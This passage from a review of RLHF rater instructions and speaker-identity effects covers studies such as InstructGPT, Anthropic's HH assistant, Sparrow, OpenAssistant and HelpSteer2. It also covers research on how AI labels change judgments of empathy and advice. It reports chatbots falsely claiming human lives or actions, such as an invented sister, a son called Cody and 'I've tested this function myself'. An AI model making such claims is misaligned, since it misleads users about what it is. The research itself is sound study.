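Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure different things. They may be right, but no student repeated a task in the same format, so it's unclear how many of the mismatches the format caused. The PRISM rater who gave one greeting three different scores shows that people can be inconsistent even when the format stays the same.

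The researchers also compared the replies that students strongly disagreed about in each format. The two sets had an overlap of only 0.25, on a scale where 1 would mean that they were identical. Replies that are simply hard to judge should cause disagreement in both formats, so the low overlap suggests that the difficulty depends partly on the task. However, with two students per reply, one careless answer could put a reply in either set.

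Dsouza and Kovatchev found that students agreed with each other to a similar degree whether they compared outputs or scored them separately. This result does not support the assumption, which developers often make, that comparisons produce more reliable data. Switching formats would probably change some labels without making them more reliable.

The format might also affect whom a rater imagines as the speaker. A rater who sees only the camping story may take it as a friendly remark, while one who sees it beside the "I'm an AI" reply is reminded that the speaker may be a machine. Dsouza and Kovatchev didn't examine this, but their design would be suited to testing it.

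### Telling people that they are training an AI

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) describes two ultimatum game experiments that changed what people thought their answers were for. In the first, 213 people each accepted or rejected 24 proposals for splitting $10, with their own share ranging from $1 to $6. About half of them learned that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. They rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the others did, but treated larger offers about the same.

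They could have been acting in their own interest, since a fairer AI would make them better offers later. The second experiment, with 335 people, therefore added a group who would never meet the AI they were training. This group also rejected unfair offers more often than people who weren't training an AI, and about as often as those who expected to meet theirs.

Participants sacrificed very little by rejecting offers, because they received only 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round. Rejecting a $3 offer could cost them at most 15 cents. People training an AI also saw a picture of a webcam beside the words "Offer used to train AI". The control group did not, so some of the effect could have come from feeling watched. Treiman and colleagues didn't explain how the AI would learn, so participants had to guess what a rejection would teach it.

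In their later series of five experiments, Treiman and colleagues invited people back and told them their answers would no longer train anything. Those who had trained an AI kept rejecting unfair offers at the higher rate. If the same happens when people rate chatbot replies, raters could carry habits from one project into another with a different purpose.

Participants may not have been trying to teach the AI anything. Kool told WashU that they "may not really be thinking about the future consequences" and may just have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The 2025 follow-up partly supports this reading. Accepting unfair offers would have earned participants more both immediately and later, so Treiman and colleagues take the refusals as a sign of intuition rather than deliberation. Mentioning AI training might similarly affect raters who don't consider what the model should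 learn.

In all of these comparisons, the purpose changed while the proposals and the mix of proposers stayed the same, so the change in behaviour can't be due to a different idea of who was making the offers.

The two experiments from 2023 also varied who made the offer, which is the closest any of this work comes to varying the speaker. Each participant got half of their offers from an AI and half from another person, and accepted the two kinds at similar rates. The difference was not statistically significant in either experiment, though it came close in the first (p = 0.051). Several earlier studies had found that people accept unfair offers more often from machines than from people. Treiman and colleagues suggest that their participants, who saw only an anonymous outline of a person, may have felt less strongly about a human proposer than people who met or saw one. We could infer little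 about chatbot replies even from a firm result, because the value of $2 doesn't depend on who offers it, while the camping story can be true only if a person is telling it.

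## What do published rater instructions say about who is speaking?

Published rater instructions differ widely on who is speaking. Under some, raters choose which "speaker" sounds more human. Others forbid the speaker to claim to have a human life, and the instructions for InstructGPT don't make clear who is speaking. The examples below date from 2019 to 2024, so they are evidence of what developers told raters in the past, and people who rate the newest models may get different instructions.

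### Speakers who should sound human

Before chatbots became general assistants, researchers often judged them on small talk. *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) describes a method developed at Facebook for comparing two such systems. A rater saw two whole conversations side by side, with each system's lines in colour and its partner's lines in grey. The rater then answered a question such as "Which speaker sounds more human?" or "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?"

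The word "speaker" could mean a person or a machine, but the first question sets a human standard, which the researchers wanted. Several of the systems were trained on PersonaChat, a collection of conversations in which each participant was given a few invented traits, such as being left-handed, and talked as if they were true. A system that described camping with its brother would therefore have been doing what it was trained to do. The organizers of an earlier competition on the same task had asked people how much they enjoyed talking to "this user".

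Li and colleagues knew that wording affects answers, so they tested 13 questions and kept the ones on which raters agreed most. "Which speaker sounds more human?" produced 76.9% agreement, and a version that asked raters to guess which speaker was human and which was a bot produced 71.4%. About 20 people answered each question, all judging the same pair of conversations, so the difference is roughly one person. The researchers also warned that high agreement doesn't guarantee that people understand a question as intended. If every rater pictures a person, agreement may be high, but the answers will be weak evidence of what the raters would want from a machine.

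These questions were for evaluation, so the answers did not train a reward model, but they could still influence a chatbot's design. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) reused the exact wording of the question about a long conversation. It also used a cheaper version of the method, in which a model talks to itself, to choose between some designs.

### InstructGPT's customer assistant

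Ouyang and colleagues published a long excerpt from the instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations. It tells raters that a user has submitted a task and that they will see several "text outputs" intended to help. It defines helpful, truthful and harmless behaviour in detail, mostly through rules about what "the output" should or should not do. This wording works well for judging whether a summary matches the original article, but less well for judging kindness, because a text can only be kind if somebody is speaking.

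One rule hints at who the speaker is. Its example of harmless behaviour is "Treating other humans with kindness, respect and consideration". Read literally, "other" implies that the speaker is human. But it could also mean people other than the user, or be a drafting mistake. A single word is weak evidence of what the researchers intended, and many raters probably didn't notice it.

Another example concerns invented personal details about the user. If someone asks for a polite reply to an email, the output should not include a made-up line such as "I can't make it this time, but am free next weekend". The user will send the email, so "I" refers to the user. The excerpt has no corresponding example of invented details about the life of the speaker answering the user. Under the truthfulness rule, the output should not mislead the user, but a rater would mark down the camping story on that basis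 only if they already took the speaker to be a machine.

Raters use the customer assistant role to settle close calls, and they also mark on the rating screen whether each output is inappropriate for a customer assistant. Ouyang and colleagues explain that this question replaced an earlier one about whether an output was "potentially harmful", which they dropped because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. A customer assistant gave raters a more definite setting. The researchers seem to have chosen the role for that practical reason, and nothing in their explanation suggests they meant it to describe what the model is.

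It is also quite loose as a standard for speakers. It rules out abuse and probably flirting, but not the camping story. The researchers had raters record whether an output expressed an opinion or a moral judgement, but the excerpt doesn't say whether either should lower the output's rank.

Some prompts specified the speaker, so raters didn't have to guess. The sample prompts in the paper include a conversation with a character who says it is an AI created by OpenAI, and another with Steven, who likes Netflix and hasn't left his home in two weeks. A reply written as Steven can mention having a brother, because Steven is a human character. The speaker is harder to determine when a user asks a question and the prompt assigns no character.

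### Did OpenAI lead its raters to picture a person?

The contractors almost certainly knew that they were judging a machine's writing. The excerpt uses the phrase "model outputs", and the contractors went through an onboarding process and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

However, instructions can tell raters that a machine wrote the text and still ask them to compare it with what people post online, as another set of InstructGPT instructions did. For a test of offensive language, OpenAI told raters it was evaluating "our AI models". The raters saw the beginning of a sentence and scored how well each output continued it. An excellent continuation was one they wouldn't be surprised to see on the internet. That standard was sensible for the task, but it had little to do with how an AI should speak.

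A more serious objection is that the excerpt comes from the final evaluations, and OpenAI gave different instructions when it collected the labels that trained the reward model. Raters put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data, but generally put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues also revised the instructions during the project, so raters may never have used the customer assistant to break ties in the training data. The question on the rating screen is somewhat better evidence about training, because the researchers say all their labellers used this interface, although its fields also changed over time.

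In the hiking pair, a rater who is quite sure that the speaker is an AI might still choose the camping story under the training priorities, because it is friendlier and answers the user's question more directly. Under the evaluation priorities, the same rater should reject it as false. A preference for human-sounding replies in the training data would therefore not prove that the raters had imagined a human. They may have noticed the falsehood but given more weight to friendliness and directness, as their instructions allowed.

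### The assistant with a son called Cody

Anthropic's instructions from the same year are much clearer. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), people chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. The detailed instructions call the speaker "the AI" or "the AI assistant". They warn that it sometimes misleadingly acts like a person who could look something up or ask a colleague, and tell raters not to reward such claims.

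One worked example closely resembles the hiking pair. A user asks how to introduce a new dog to the family cat. In one reply, the assistant says that its own family has three cats and two dogs on a farm, and that its son Cody recommends introducing the animals slowly and in a controlled way. Anthropic labels this reply misleading and dishonest, because the assistant "does not have pets or a son". Another reply, which Anthropic labels a "great response", gives nearly the same advice without the farm or Cody and also suggests seeing a vet or trainer. A rater who had studied this example would have little doubt about how to judge the camping story.

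Yet under the same instructions, the assistant should be helpful in the way "a friend or subject-expert" would be. It may show empathy and understanding, as long as it doesn't claim "its own independent life". The human roles describe how useful and considerate the help should be, while being an AI limits what the assistant can say about itself. This division is workable, although a friend's advice often draws on personal experience, which the assistant must leave out.

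It is less clear how many raters absorbed these instructions. The basic instructions appeared in a pop-up window, and the worked examples were on a separate, linked page. About 30 regular workers also received advice over Slack to ask the model "Do you have a family?" and encourage it to admit that it was an AI. Otherwise, the researchers largely let workers rely on their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. Workers and researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, but this figure covers every kind of reply, so it can't show how often workers ignored the rule against pretending to be a person.

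Anthropic's own researchers did not always follow that rule. They wrote a separate prompt to make a model more helpful, honest and harmless. In one of its sample coding conversations, the assistant provides code and says "I've tested this function myself". A human programmer could truthfully say this. The claim is easy to miss because it sounds like ordinary good service, and raters could overlook similar claims for the same reason.

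### Sparrow's rules against a human identity

DeepMind went further with Sparrow, a chatbot that answered factual questions and could search the web. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wrote 23 rules for it, and four concern claims to be like a person:

- Sparrow should not pretend to have a body or be able to move in one.
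- It should not build a relationship with the user.
- It should not claim preferences, feelings, opinions or religious beliefs.
- It should not pretend to have a human identity or life history, which covers family and memories.

Another rule forbids it from claiming to have done anything in the real world, such as sending an email. The camping story breaks several of these rules.

Glaese and colleagues gave two reasons for rules of this kind. The first is that people who think of a chatbot as a person may rely on it too much or use it unsafely. The second, which bears directly on imagined speakers, is that raters "might not otherwise penalise" some incorrect statements, such as a claim to have a physical body. The researchers expected this but report no test of what raters do without the rule. Still, they had watched raters at work, and their expectation suggests that they did not trust a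 general request for good answers to make raters penalise such statements.

However, the rules governed only some of the judgments. In one task, DeepMind showed participants a single rule, asked them to talk Sparrow into breaking it, and then asked whether Sparrow had broken it. In a separate task, raters read an unfinished conversation and chose the best of several next lines. Sometimes the next line was Sparrow's and sometimes it was the user's, because a model was writing both parts. A line about having a brother could be fine from the user but not from Sparrow. The screen showed raters whose turn it was, but they had to work out what made a line good for that speaker.

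Glaese and colleagues brought the two kinds of judgment together during training. Leaving aside penalties for length and bad formatting, Sparrow's reward for a reply was

reward = preference score + average score across the rules,

with each score adjusted to a common scale. A charming story about a brother could therefore earn a high preference score and lose some of that advantage for breaking the rules. Whether it came out ahead would depend on how much raters liked it. Keeping the judgments separate has a benefit for anyone studying the data, because a dislike of false human claims doesn't disappear into a general preference.

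In the rule ratings, the four highest violation rates among the 23 rules were for rules against talking like a person. The chatbots broke the rule on feelings and opinions in 41% of the ratings collected for it. The rates were 33% for human identity, 30% for having a body and 28% for relationships, compared with 14% for insults and 9% for threats. Many of the participants were deliberately trying to cause violations, and the ratings came from many versions of the model, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary conversations. But they suggest that raters would have seen many human-sounding claims if nobody had told the model to avoid them.

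DeepMind gave raters training as well as written instructions. Raters first worked through five to ten examples and saw the correct answers with explanations, and DeepMind discarded data from anyone who failed too many comprehension checks. This training may have mattered as much as the rules, since practice with feedback changed people's choices more than a reworded question did in the driving game described earlier. Even so, raters choosing the best of three continuations agreed only 67% of the time.

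### People writing as a language model

OpenAssistant was a volunteer project to build an open dataset for training chatbots. It reversed the usual arrangement by having people write most of the assistant's replies. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers contributed and that people wrote all but 8,576 of the 161,443 messages. The project called the two roles in a conversation "prompter" and "assistant", and a person or a machine could play either one.

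Volunteers writing the assistant's replies had to write as if they were a program. If a user asked for an opinion, the guidelines required them to give at least two common viewpoints without presenting any as the assistant's own. If the user insisted, the volunteer was to explain that by default the assistant has no personal opinions and "can only try to emulate others' viewpoints". Replies on medicine, law and other risky subjects should warn that the assistant, as a language model, can get things wrong. Replies also shouldn't include facts that the assistant couldn't know, such as the current weather, even if the volunteer could know them.

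The guidelines instructed volunteers to rank replies by how well each reply followed them, with accuracy and helpfulness first, so rules about how the assistant should speak also affected which reply should rank higher. "I love them!" would be a poor answer to the hiker because the assistant has no opinions of its own. The invented brother is a less clear case because the guidelines have no rule about inventing a family. A rater would have to infer one from the demand for verified information.

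This is strong evidence that raters can judge a text by the norms of a speaker who didn't write it. OpenAssistant's volunteers knew that a person had probably written the text but judged it as the words of a language model, the reverse of the InstructGPT case. People can evidently follow such an instruction well enough to produce a large dataset, though nobody checked how consistently the rankers kept the language model in mind.

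One cleaning step may have worked against the guidelines. Some volunteers were pasting in text from ChatGPT, so Kilcher and colleagues removed messages containing telltale phrases such as "as a large language model". A volunteer who followed the instruction to warn users about the limits of a language model could have written nearly the same words, and anyone who added "large" risked losing their message. The researchers don't report how many genuine replies they removed.

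### Leaving out questions about identity

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset avoids part of the problem by not ranking certain conversations. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) includes the full guidelines for about 1,000 American raters. These begin by saying that the two responses come from "different AI systems/humans". This was accurate, since people had written 5.9% of the responses and various models the rest, but raters couldn't tell from the instructions who or what had written a particular response.

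Raters had to flag and skip any task in which a user asked about the assistant's own identity, licence, usage or characteristics. They could rate answers to "Who created ChatGPT?", which is a question about the world, but not to "Hi ChatGPT, who created you?" When a user merely addressed the model as ChatGPT, raters were to ignore whether it accepted the name or said that it was a different model. Wang and colleagues do not explain these rules, but a likely reason is that the responses came from several sources and the dataset was meant for anyone to use, so no single answer about identity would have been right for everybody.

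The exclusion removes the questions where a rater would most obviously have to think about who is speaking, but first-person claims also appear in answers to other questions. The reply about Cody, for example, answered a question about pets. Under HelpSteer2's guidelines, a rater would score that reply for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and would lower the correctness score for false information. But whether the claim about Cody is false depends on whether the speaker is one of the "AI systems" or one of the "humans".

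It is also unclear exactly what the exclusion covers. The hiker's question about liking mountains might count as a question about the assistant's characteristics, or it might be small talk. The guidelines treat "Can you speak French?" as a valid task and accept either yes or no as a possible answer. That question is about what the assistant can do, but it appears in a passage explaining which tasks count as English.

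### Comparing the instructions

| Instructions | What the speaker is called | Human role or comparison | Rules on self-description | Left to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACUTE-EVAL, by Li and colleagues | "Speaker" | Sounding human is one of the tests | None | What makes somebody sound human or good to talk to |
| InstructGPT's final evaluations, by Ouyang and colleagues | "Text outputs", later "model outputs" | Customer assistant | None in the excerpt | Who is speaking when the prompt doesn't say |
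| Anthropic's assistant, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | "AI assistant" | Friend or subject-expert | No invented life or human abilities; should admit to being an AI | Most of what counts as helpful |
| Sparrow, by Glaese and colleagues | "Sparrow" or "the agent" | None | No body, feelings, opinions, human identity or relationship with the user | Which reply is best overall |
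| OpenAssistant, by Kilcher and colleagues | "The assistant", described as a language model | None | No personal opinions by default | Whether invented personal facts break a rule |
| HelpSteer2, by Wang and colleagues | "AI systems/humans", later "the model" | Experts, as a measure of difficult language | None; raters skip questions about the assistant's identity | Whether a personal claim is an error |

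Six documents can show that developers have handled the question of who is speaking in several ways, but not which way most of them chose. Nor do they establish a trend from chatbots that should sound human in 2019 to assistants that should admit to being machines. HelpSteer2 is the most recent of the six and gives the least detail about the speaker. The projects also had different aims, and small talk calls for a different speaker from factual search.

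The instructions that name an AI also differ on how it should behave, so raters who all imagine an AI could still choose different replies. Suppose a user's dog has died and the reply begins "I'm so sorry, that breaks my heart." Anthropic's raters could accept the sympathy, since their instructions allow empathy and use a friend as the model of good help. A rater applying Sparrow's rules would have to object to the claim of feeling. OpenAssistant's instructions encourage a friendly tone and have no rule on emotions.

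The instructions also differ on whether the assistant can have opinions. Sparrow must not claim any, and OpenAssistant's default character has none, though it can present other people's. The published excerpts from Anthropic's instructions have no rule on this. The instructions are more alike on professional advice. Sparrow should suggest seeing a doctor, OpenAssistant should tell users not to act without a professional's opinion, and Anthropic wanted more humility on sensitive questions and encouragement to seek expert help.

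An instruction such as "judge this as an AI's reply" would settle how to rate the camping story but leave many other judgments open. To get consistent labels on warmth or opinions, developers would also have to say what they want an AI to be like. Otherwise each rater will apply their own idea of how machines should talk.

### What outsiders can't see

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF resembles both survey research, because it collects and combines people's judgments, and content moderation, because it determines what a model may say. They concentrate on how developers choose and instruct raters, and find that current projects fall short of established survey standards in several respects. One is construct validity, or whether a question measures what it is supposed to measure. A question about which reply is better has poor construct validity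 if half the raters are judging a person and the other half a program.

They also object that developers tell raters in advance how to interpret "good" behaviour, so the resulting labels reflect a narrow set of values. The published instructions only partly support this objection. Sparrow's 23 rules fit the description well, but Anthropic largely let workers define helpfulness for themselves, and InstructGPT's detailed definitions of good behaviour don't cover the speaker. Instructions can cover some matters strictly and omit others, and raters who have pages of rules to follow may not notice what is missing.

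They also complain that developers filter out disagreement or collapse it into a single answer. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues recruited extra raters when the first three disagreed strongly, kept the three closest ratings, and then dropped about 10% of the samples because the raters still differed too much. Together with other checks, this removed roughly half of all ratings. Much of the discarded work was probably careless. But if two careful raters had imagined different speakers, their disagreement would have looked the same as carelessness, and the published dataset would not show it.

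D'Alonzo and colleagues examined OpenAI's technical reports, product documentation and system cards (documents released with a model that describe its testing and risks) from 2017 onwards. They conclude that current disclosure about RLHF is not enough for outsiders to evaluate whose values the finished systems reflect. Their close reading covers only one company, so it is weaker evidence about others, though Lambert found similar gaps among open models.

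OpenAI and Anthropic now also publish general documents on how their models should behave, OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. These could give every rater the same speaker to imagine, but only if the relevant parts reach the raters. A company might train raters on the whole document, turn parts of it into short rules as DeepMind did for Sparrow, or put it into the prompt of a language model that rates in their place. Each of these methods could change the description of the speaker. Anthropic's 2022 instructions were split between a pop-up, a linked page and Slack messages, and a worker who read only the pop-up would not have read about Cody.

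A public description of the assistant is therefore weak evidence of what raters had in mind. Outsiders would also need to see the instructions behind a particular set of labels, including any examples and later clarifications, and know which raters received them. The InstructGPT paper is unusually open, but it prints only an excerpt from the instructions for its final evaluations and summarises how the training instructions differed.

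## Do people judge the same words differently when a machine says them?

People do judge the same words differently when a machine says them, but how differently depends heavily on the words. They readily accept a remark about a childhood or a pet from a human but reject it from a machine. They also find sympathy less convincing when they believe a machine wrote it, but this difference is much smaller, and the speaker has almost no effect on how clear they find advice. In nearly all of this research, people scored one reply at a time instead of choosing between two, so a lower score for a machine doesn't always mean that a rater would choose a different reply.

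### Claims of experience

Gros and colleagues surveyed people about what "Robot R" and a human could truthfully say, using about 900 two-turn exchanges from nine sources, including Reddit threads, restaurant bookings, small talk between crowd workers and conversations with a real chatbot. Some participants read that R was a futuristic humanoid robot, and others read that it was "a friendly chatbot from the year 2027". The researchers had 286 participants left after filtering out poor responses.

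Participants rated from 1 to 5 how possible each reply was for R or a human, and how comfortable they would be with either one saying it. The researchers counted a reply as possible for R if its mean and median ratings were both at least 3.

About half of PersonaChat's invented traits failed this test, as did about a third of the replies from Blender, the chatbot described in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*. The failure rate was roughly 30% for small talk between crowd workers, 20% for Reddit and 14% for conversations in which one speaker drew on Wikipedia. Almost nothing failed in MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about tasks such as booking a table.

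One of Blender's lines closely resembles the camping story from the hiking example. Blender's reply to a hello includes "I have an older sister, she's my best friend". All four raters gave this the lowest possible score for truthfulness as a chatbot's line, and an average of 4 when they imagined a human saying it. On comfort, three of them gave the chatbot a 1 and the fourth gave it a 5.

Each participant also explained one set of ratings. The researchers sorted 215 explanations into categories, all from people who gave at least one rating of 3 or lower. The averages for some categories show how the gap between the speakers varies with the content.

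| Subject of the explanation | Number | Possible for R | Possible for a human | Comfortable from R | Comfortable from a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth, childhood or past | 6 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| Children or pets | 9 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Videos, songs and similar activities | 5 | 1.2 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| Feelings or preferences | 25 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| Casual tone or humour | 8 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
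| Rude or sensitive content | 6 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Formulaic wording | 4 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

These groups are tiny, and everyone in them had objected to something, so the averages are weak evidence about replies in general. The contrasts are still useful. People disliked rudeness equally from a human and a machine, but formulaic wording bothered them much more from a human. This suggests that a rater who pictures a person might mark down a stock phrase they would accept from a program.

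The table also shows that people don't always mind hearing a machine say something it can't truthfully say. Participants thought R couldn't truthfully claim to have enjoyed a video or a song, but they were fairly comfortable with the claim. Only about 30% of the PersonaChat traits made them uncomfortable, far fewer than they judged impossible. A rater picking the better reply could therefore choose one they know is false. Some of these judgments have probably changed since 2022 because chatbots can now process recordings, but the ones about childhoods and pets are unlikely to have changed much.

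### How far to trust the gap

The survey made the speaker hard to ignore. Everyone answered the question about R first and then the one about a human, so some people may have raised their second answer to mark the contrast. The word "truthfully" also drew attention to facts about the speaker, which an instruction to pick the better reply does not do. Gros and colleagues recognise that the word could confuse ratings of ordinary facts, though participants rarely mentioned factual accuracy in their explanations.

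Data quality was poor as well. Only 47% of the surveys passed all the filters, and 80 of the 215 explanations were too vague to classify. One filter removed people whose answers strongly contradicted the instruction page's examples of what a machine can and can't say. This was a sensible way to catch careless workers, but it also left a group more likely to share the researchers' view of machines. None of these problems could easily produce a gap of three points or more on a five-point scale. They matter more for replies near the middle, where someone who answered 3 had only about an even chance of answering 3 again.

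The type of machine made little difference to the ratings, far less than whether the speaker was a machine at all. Excluding the booking conversations, possibility averaged 3.62 for the humanoid and 3.48 for the chatbot, and comfort was practically the same for both.

Based on these results, Gros and colleagues recommend asking raters whether a dialogue is good "for an AI chatbot". They think raters who are only asked whether it is good or friendly probably assume a human speaker. Their survey can't confirm this, because they always told respondents who was speaking. But if they are right, raters asked the usual question would approve many claims like the one about the sister.

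They also tried telling the model, instead of the rater, who the speaker was. They gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, a prompt describing a conversation with an AI assistant, followed by 40 human turns that tended to draw replies impossible for a machine. About 17% of GPT-3's replies were still impossible, with an uncertainty range of 8% to 25%.

### Sympathy

Many expressions of sympathy make no claim about the speaker. "That must have been terrifying for both of you" is about the listener's situation, so a program can produce it without inventing a personal history. "I'm so sorry" does imply a feeling, though people often say it as a formula. Whether the speaker is a person or a machine should therefore matter less for sympathy than for a claim to have a sister, and the experiments support this.

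In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a complicated situation they were facing. Each person later received a reply written by either another participant or Microsoft's Bing Chat. To separate the text from its label, the researchers told some people that the reply came from a human and others that it came from Bing Chat, regardless of who had written it. A Korean lab's statistics exercise, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, reruns the analysis on the published data from 455 people.

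On a seven-point scale of feeling heard, people who saw the human label averaged 5.81 and people who saw the AI label averaged 5.13. The effect size (d) is 0.49, so a random person from the first group would feel more heard than a random person from the second about 64% of the time. The label had a larger effect on how connected people felt to the responder (0.93 points) and a smaller one on how accurately they thought the reply captured what they had said (0.32 points). This makes sense, because people can judge a reply's accuracy from the words alone, but their sense of connection depends partly on who they think wrote it.

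Bing Chat's replies scored 0.57 points higher than the human ones on feeling heard, so the label mattered about as much as the text. When the labels were true, the two effects nearly cancelled out, and people felt about equally heard by the AI and the human.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote every reply, and only the label varied. People again rated replies as more empathic and supportive when they were labelled as human. In the first study, participants waited 60 seconds while "the other participant" or the AI supposedly wrote to them. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) reports that this first study had 725 participants and an effect size of d = 0.34 for empathy.

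Zhao repeated the study with a newer model and 272 participants with usable data. Participants who believed a human wrote the reply rated its empathy 9.15 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.46 for those who believed an AI wrote it. The effect size was d = 0.47, but the sample is too small for this to be good evidence that the effect has grown. The result does suggest that the effect wasn't limited to one model.

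People seem to discount some parts of empathy more than others. Rubin and colleagues divide empathy into understanding a person, sharing their feelings and caring about them, and they found that the label's effect came mostly from replies that emphasised feeling and care. Zhao found a similar pattern, with clear differences for feeling and care but not for understanding (p = 0.078). A program can plausibly understand a description of a bad week, but it is much more doubtful that it can care, so the speaker matters more when a reply depends on caring.

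### Distrust or a different standard?

*AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and describes two opposing effects. People rate AI-written text as more empathic than human-written text, but they rate any text as less empathic when they believe an AI wrote it. The review covers 23 studies, according to APS Observer's *Teaching*, which also relays two possible explanations for the lower ratings. People may distrust machines in general, or they may find a caring message deceptive when it comes from something that can't care.

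Only the second explanation involves a speaker norm. It fits the finding that perceived care drops more than perceived understanding, a difference that general distrust would not predict. But both explanations could easily apply at once, and most of the studies are too short to show whether the penalty fades as people get used to chatbots.

A rater who compares two replies for a preference label normally attributes both to the same speaker. If the rater trusts machines less and takes a point off each reply, the choice stays the same. Believing that the speaker is a machine changes the label only if it lowers the rater's score for one reply more than the other.

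In Yin and colleagues' data, the AI label lowered scores for Bing Chat's replies and for the human replies by almost the same amount, so it didn't change which kind of text made people feel more heard. This is somewhat surprising, because the human writers more often shared their own experiences, which would be false coming from Bing Chat. Perhaps too few did so to affect the average. With roughly 115 people in each combination of author and label, the study could also have missed a difference of up to about half a point between the two drops.

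Rubin and colleagues' results suggest that the penalty for an AI label can vary between replies. If the label mainly lowers the scores of replies that emphasise feeling and care, a rater who pictures a machine should be more willing to choose a practical reply over a tender one. This prediction is reasonable, but the participants were scoring replies to their own problems rather than choosing between two replies to someone else's.

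Outsiders' judgments are closer to what raters do. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people rated replies to other people's troubles and still found the AI's more compassionate after learning who had written each one. But scores don't always predict what people want, as *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* shows.

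### Opinions and social manner

Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Dehumanizing Machines*, showed 350 Americans real chatbot outputs and asked them to highlight whatever seemed human-like, then rewrite each output so that it seemed less human or not human at all. Two people saw each of the 700 outputs. At least one of the two found something human-like in about 80% of them.

Participants found signs of feelings or opinions in 46% of the outputs, social skills in 42%, and physical actions in 18%. People judge human and machine speakers most differently when the speaker claims to have a body or to have done something in the world. But opinions and friendliness are more common, so a moderate effect on how people judge them could change more labels than a large effect on claims about bodies or actions.

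When editing opinions, participants typically kept the view but removed the person who held it. One participant changed "My favorite movie is" to "An iconic movie is". Others attributed a claim to historians or added a hedge. OpenAssistant's guidelines follow a similar principle. Some participants went further and objected to any discussion of subjects such as spirituality, arguing that a machine couldn't understand them.

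They also cut apologies, thanks and eager offers of help, and one said such language "sounds like a customer service person". InstructGPT's raters settled close calls by picturing a customer assistant, so they would have had good reason to reward the same phrases. Another participant marked "Great!" as human-like, but then added that it wasn't very human-like after all, because AI systems often open with a stock remark of that kind. The same words can remind one reader of a customer service worker and another of a chatbot, and the second association will probably become more common as people spend more time with chatbots.

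These edits show what people associate with humans. They are weaker evidence of what people would rate lower, because the researchers asked for less human text, not better text. Afterwards, many participants said that human-like replies were easier to deal with, more natural and more entertaining. Many also called them creepy or worried that they could mislead people. A rater could hold both views and give either one more weight when choosing between two replies.

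A related question is whether people accept a machine as a persuader at all. Gros and colleagues took some of their lines from conversations in which one person urges another to give to charity. With R as the persuader, participants judged about 90% of its lines possible. The six people whose explanations concerned marketing or money were uncomfortable with the lines from R (1.5 out of 5), but they weren't much more comfortable hearing them from a human (2.3). This suggests that people object to the sales pitch more than to the machine making it. These ratings don't show whether the same argument would persuade fewer people if it were labeled as coming from an AI.

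### Plain information

Labels can also change how people judge information that isn't about its author, but they mostly change how far people trust it. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, three groups of about 350 people read medical advice that supposedly came from a human, an AI, or a human working with an AI. People rated the advice as more empathetic (d = 0.27) and more reliable (d = 0.28) when it was labelled as human rather than AI, but there was no detectable difference in how easy they found it to understand. They rated advice labelled as coming from a human and an AI together no more favourably than advice labelled as coming from an AI alone.

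Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true*, found the same kind of distrust among 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false, and even when humans had written them. Participants assumed that an AI had produced the labeled headlines without any human involvement, but they didn't take the label to mean "false".

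A headline means the same thing whoever wrote it, so readers probably treated the authorship label as evidence of how reliable the headline was. This kind of distrust should have little effect on which reply a rater prefers when both come from the same AI. It could matter if one reply has to be taken on trust and the other gives the reader a way to check it, because a suspicious rater would have more reason to prefer the second.

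Broader results also support the division between feelings and facts. *DESCRIPTIVE STATISTICS*, the published output of a meta-analysis, combines 440 effects from 172 studies of how people respond to things labelled as AI. The average penalty was d = 0.21, with 0.31 for emotional responses and 0.11 for cognitive ones. In studies from 2020 onwards, the cognitive penalty had disappeared (0.02 in the AI's favour), while an emotional penalty of 0.17 remained.

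The AI penalty also depended on the human used for comparison. It was 0.27 against an expert and about zero against a non-expert. In a rating task, it therefore matters which human the rater imagines. A rater who imagines a doctor may hold a medical reply to quite different standards than one who imagines a neighbour.

These averages call for some caution because the studies cover algorithms, robots and business decisions as well as text, and none appeared after 2023. Their results also vary so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a very large penalty to a strong preference for AI. The fall in the cognitive penalty might be due to better systems, greater familiarity with them, or a change in what researchers studied.

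### What readers expect before they judge

People's beliefs about a speaker affect how they understand a sentence before they rate it. *Speaker effects in language comprehension* (Wu and Cai, 2026) reviews experiments in which listeners hear an ordinary sentence from an unexpected person, such as a grown man rather than a little girl saying he can't sleep without his teddy bear. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a difference within about half a second. The N400, a brain signal that peaks roughly 400 milliseconds after a word appears, tends to be larger when the word doesn't fit the meaning the listener expected.

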